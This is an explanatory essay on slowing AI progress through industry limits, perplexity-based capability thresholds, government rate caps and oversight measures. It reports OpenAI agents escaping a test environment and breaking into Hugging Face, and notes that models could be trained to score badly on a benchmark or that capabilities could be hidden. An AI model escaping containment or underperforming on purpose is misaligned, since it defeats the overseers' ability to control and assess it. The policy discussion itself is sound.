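Fast AI progress could endanger the wider world even if the economy keeps changing at its ordinary pace. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of adopting AI across an organisation. A criminal could use a new model on the day of its release to break into a hospital's computers, while the hospital might take years to approve the same model for its own defence.

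### Could companies agree on a limit?

AI companies could also slow takeoff on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just paused parts of its development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also called for an international body with the power to slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

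On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Takeoff would then happen in steps. If the transition would otherwise take one year, and companies spent six months proving their safeguards at each of five limits, it would take three and a half years.

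A limit needs a measure that every company can use. Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It is called perplexity, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, describes it as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. For a text of N tokens:

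perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that no company's model could go below.

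Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't need anyone to grade answers. Companies would have to agree on the text and on how to adjust for the size of tokens. If two models give a text the same overall probability but the second splits it into twice as many tokens, the first could have a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this. A harder problem is that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token when they were still bad at most jobs. No perplexity value therefore obviously corresponds to human-level AI, and it's unclear how to use perplexity to measure how far a model has surpassed people.

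On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long coding projects without making it any better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its agents. It could also train a model to do badly on the agreed text without making it worse at anything else.

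Kaplan's objections are serious because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning. Perplexity might still work as one measure among several, for instance as a check on pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would restrict the part of development that is easiest to measure, and companies could still speed up the rest.

### Pacing automated research

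Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Like Anthropic's acceleration threshold, this limit applies to the speed of progress, whereas Altman and Brockman's limits apply to the level AI has reached. A government could cap progress at 16 points a year on the Epoch index, roughly the steady pace in the earlier example. A gain of 80 points that would otherwise take one year would then take five. However, the cap would work only as well as the index measures capabilities, and companies would have a reason to hide what their models can do.

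They also suggest measures that don't depend on a single score:

- Companies would have to monitor their automated research properly before they could continue it.
- Data centre operators would prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else.
- Some automated research systems would run only on isolated networks, so that they couldn't copy themselves out.
- Independent inspectors might work inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

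These powers also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that if the rules are badly designed, a government could use them to slow every company except one it favoured. Slowing AI would also postpone its benefits, such as new medical treatments.

Competition makes any limit on AI or robots hard to keep. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the methods for building advanced AI are well known, and that rivals and freely downloadable models catch up within months. They see no AI equivalent to the scarcity of enriched uranium, which controls on nuclear weapons could rely on. Binder argues similarly that if one American state banned robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China could end up with a vastly larger industrial base.

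A lead of a few months is more secure if the company keeps accelerating than if it pauses. If a company is three months ahead and pauses alone for six, it will probably lose its lead. But if AI progress inside the company became ten times faster, it would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace in those three months, and rivals without similar agents might never catch up. Some rivals also train on the output of the leaders' best models, so if all the leaders slowed down together, these followers would probably slow down too.

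Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium as a point of control, because only a few companies have enough of them to train a leading model or run millions of agents, and large data centres are hard to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan think controls on chip exports do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and they may well be right about models that already exist. Limits on new training runs and large-scale automated research are more practical, since both need a lot of chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to check compliance before they need them. Better algorithms will make such limits harder to enforce every year. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years, so an agreement would have to cover more companies over time to remain effective.
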